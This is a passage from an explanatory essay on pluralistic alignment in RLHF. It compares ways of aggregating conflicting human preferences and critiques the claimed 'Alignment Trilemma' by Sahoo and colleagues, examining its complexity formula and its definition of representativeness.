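The 52% comes from 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. Matching the population satisfies fewer people than following the majority, although the minority sometimes gets the answer it prefers. Matching suits stories and pictures, where variety across many outputs matters, and simulations of surveys. It is a poor way to answer a medical question, because a patient gains nothing from a one-in-five chance of being told a popular myth.

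Overton pluralism doesn't necessarily require more than one score, because a reward model scores a whole response, and a response can contain several views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports the argument that ordinary training already moves models partway toward this, since long answers often mention a few perspectives. But *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* says that RLHF may do this only as far as users prefer such answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to use RLHF to teach one small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

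### When there can be only one answer

The main objection to all these alternatives is that a system that must give one answer still has to settle the conflict somehow. If a school asks for one letter to all parents about sex education, the letter will either include certain topics or leave them out. Some parents would dislike the letter whether the system used a MaxMin rule, a Nash policy, an ensemble or a constitution.

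Casper and colleagues, who strongly criticised the single reward function, accept this point. They write that modelling each evaluator, tuning models to individuals and using better aggregation can ease the problem of majority rule, but that none of these can align one system with groups whose views conflict. They add that societies constantly face the same problem. Democracies don't satisfy everyone either, but people tend to find them more acceptable than the alternatives. On this view, developers should ask whether people could accept the method used to combine their preferences.

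The objection also applies to methods that avoid scores during training. A Nash policy or an ensemble ends up giving each response with some frequency, and a single score for each response, combined with a KL penalty, could in principle have produced the same frequencies, as in the surgeons example. The alternatives differ from ordinary RLHF in the information they use to set those frequencies and in who can see and change the trade-offs.

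Many requests don't need one answer for everyone, though. A chatbot talks to people separately, so it can write a religious condolence for one user and a secular one for another. When it doesn't know which a user wants, it can ask or offer both. In such cases, a fixed compromise needlessly gives people something other than what they want.

Asking the user questions takes time, and someone who wants a quick translation won't want to answer three questions first. A system that carries out a long task alone may have nobody to ask. To offer a list of answers, someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include and which comes first. Leaving the choice to the user works badly when the result affects someone else, as with a request for help in tracking a former partner. Many people will also keep whatever setting the developer chose. Each of these options replaces a large decision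 about content with smaller decisions about procedure, and people who disagree about the content may find those easier to accept.

### A claimed three-way trade-off

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the more sweeping claim that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, be feasible to run, and withstand attacks or changing conditions. They call this the "Alignment Trilemma" and say they prove it. If they were right, better methods of combining preferences would soon reach a limit.

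The paper gives only an informal statement of the theorem, along with a formula that it doesn't derive. According to the formula, the number of computing operations must be at least proportional to

κ × 2ᵈ / (ε² × n × δ)

where d is the number of dimensions of context, n is apparently the size of the population, ε is the permitted error in representing people, δ is the permitted chance of failure and κ is a constant. Since n is in the denominator, doubling the population would halve the minimum cost, although the paper argues that larger populations make alignment harder. With 50 dimensions, a million people, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ = 1, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ operations. A single modern AI chip can do that in roughly ten seconds.

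The definition of representing people is also too weak to support the claim. A policy counts as representative if the system's estimate of its average value to the population is within ε of the truth. In the student-aid example, leaving out the grant information is worth 0 to everyone. A system that estimates this value as 0 therefore counts as perfectly representative, even though it has ignored the poorer students. Estimating an average also takes relatively few ratings. If people rate a policy between 0 and 1, a random sample of 2,500 ratings gives a standard error of at most 0.01, whether the population is a million or eight billion.

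A chatbot that refuses every request would satisfy all three conditions if the minimum acceptable value were low enough. Its value is easy to estimate, it takes almost no compute to run, and no prompt changes its behaviour. To rule this out, the theorem would need a threshold for how good a policy must be, and Sahoo and colleagues admit that they set none.

The factor 2ᵈ is the number of situations that d yes-or-no features can describe. It would matter if a system had to learn the right behaviour separately in each one. Neural networks can learn to recognise cats in black-and-white pictures of a thousand dots, even though 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such pictures are possible, because what they learn from some pictures carries over to others. A proof would have to show that what a system learns about human values doesn't carry over between situations. The paper describes its calculations as "complexity sketches"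 that rely on the worst case and may overstate the resources needed.

The claim reflects real tensions. SharedRep-RLHF's results show that a reward model for a small group is unreliable when the group supplies little data, and a system that gives a few annotators more influence also gives more influence to anyone who infiltrates them. But both problems are matters of degree, and a developer can reduce the first by recruiting more annotators from the small group. That costs money but doesn't require an exponential amount of computing.
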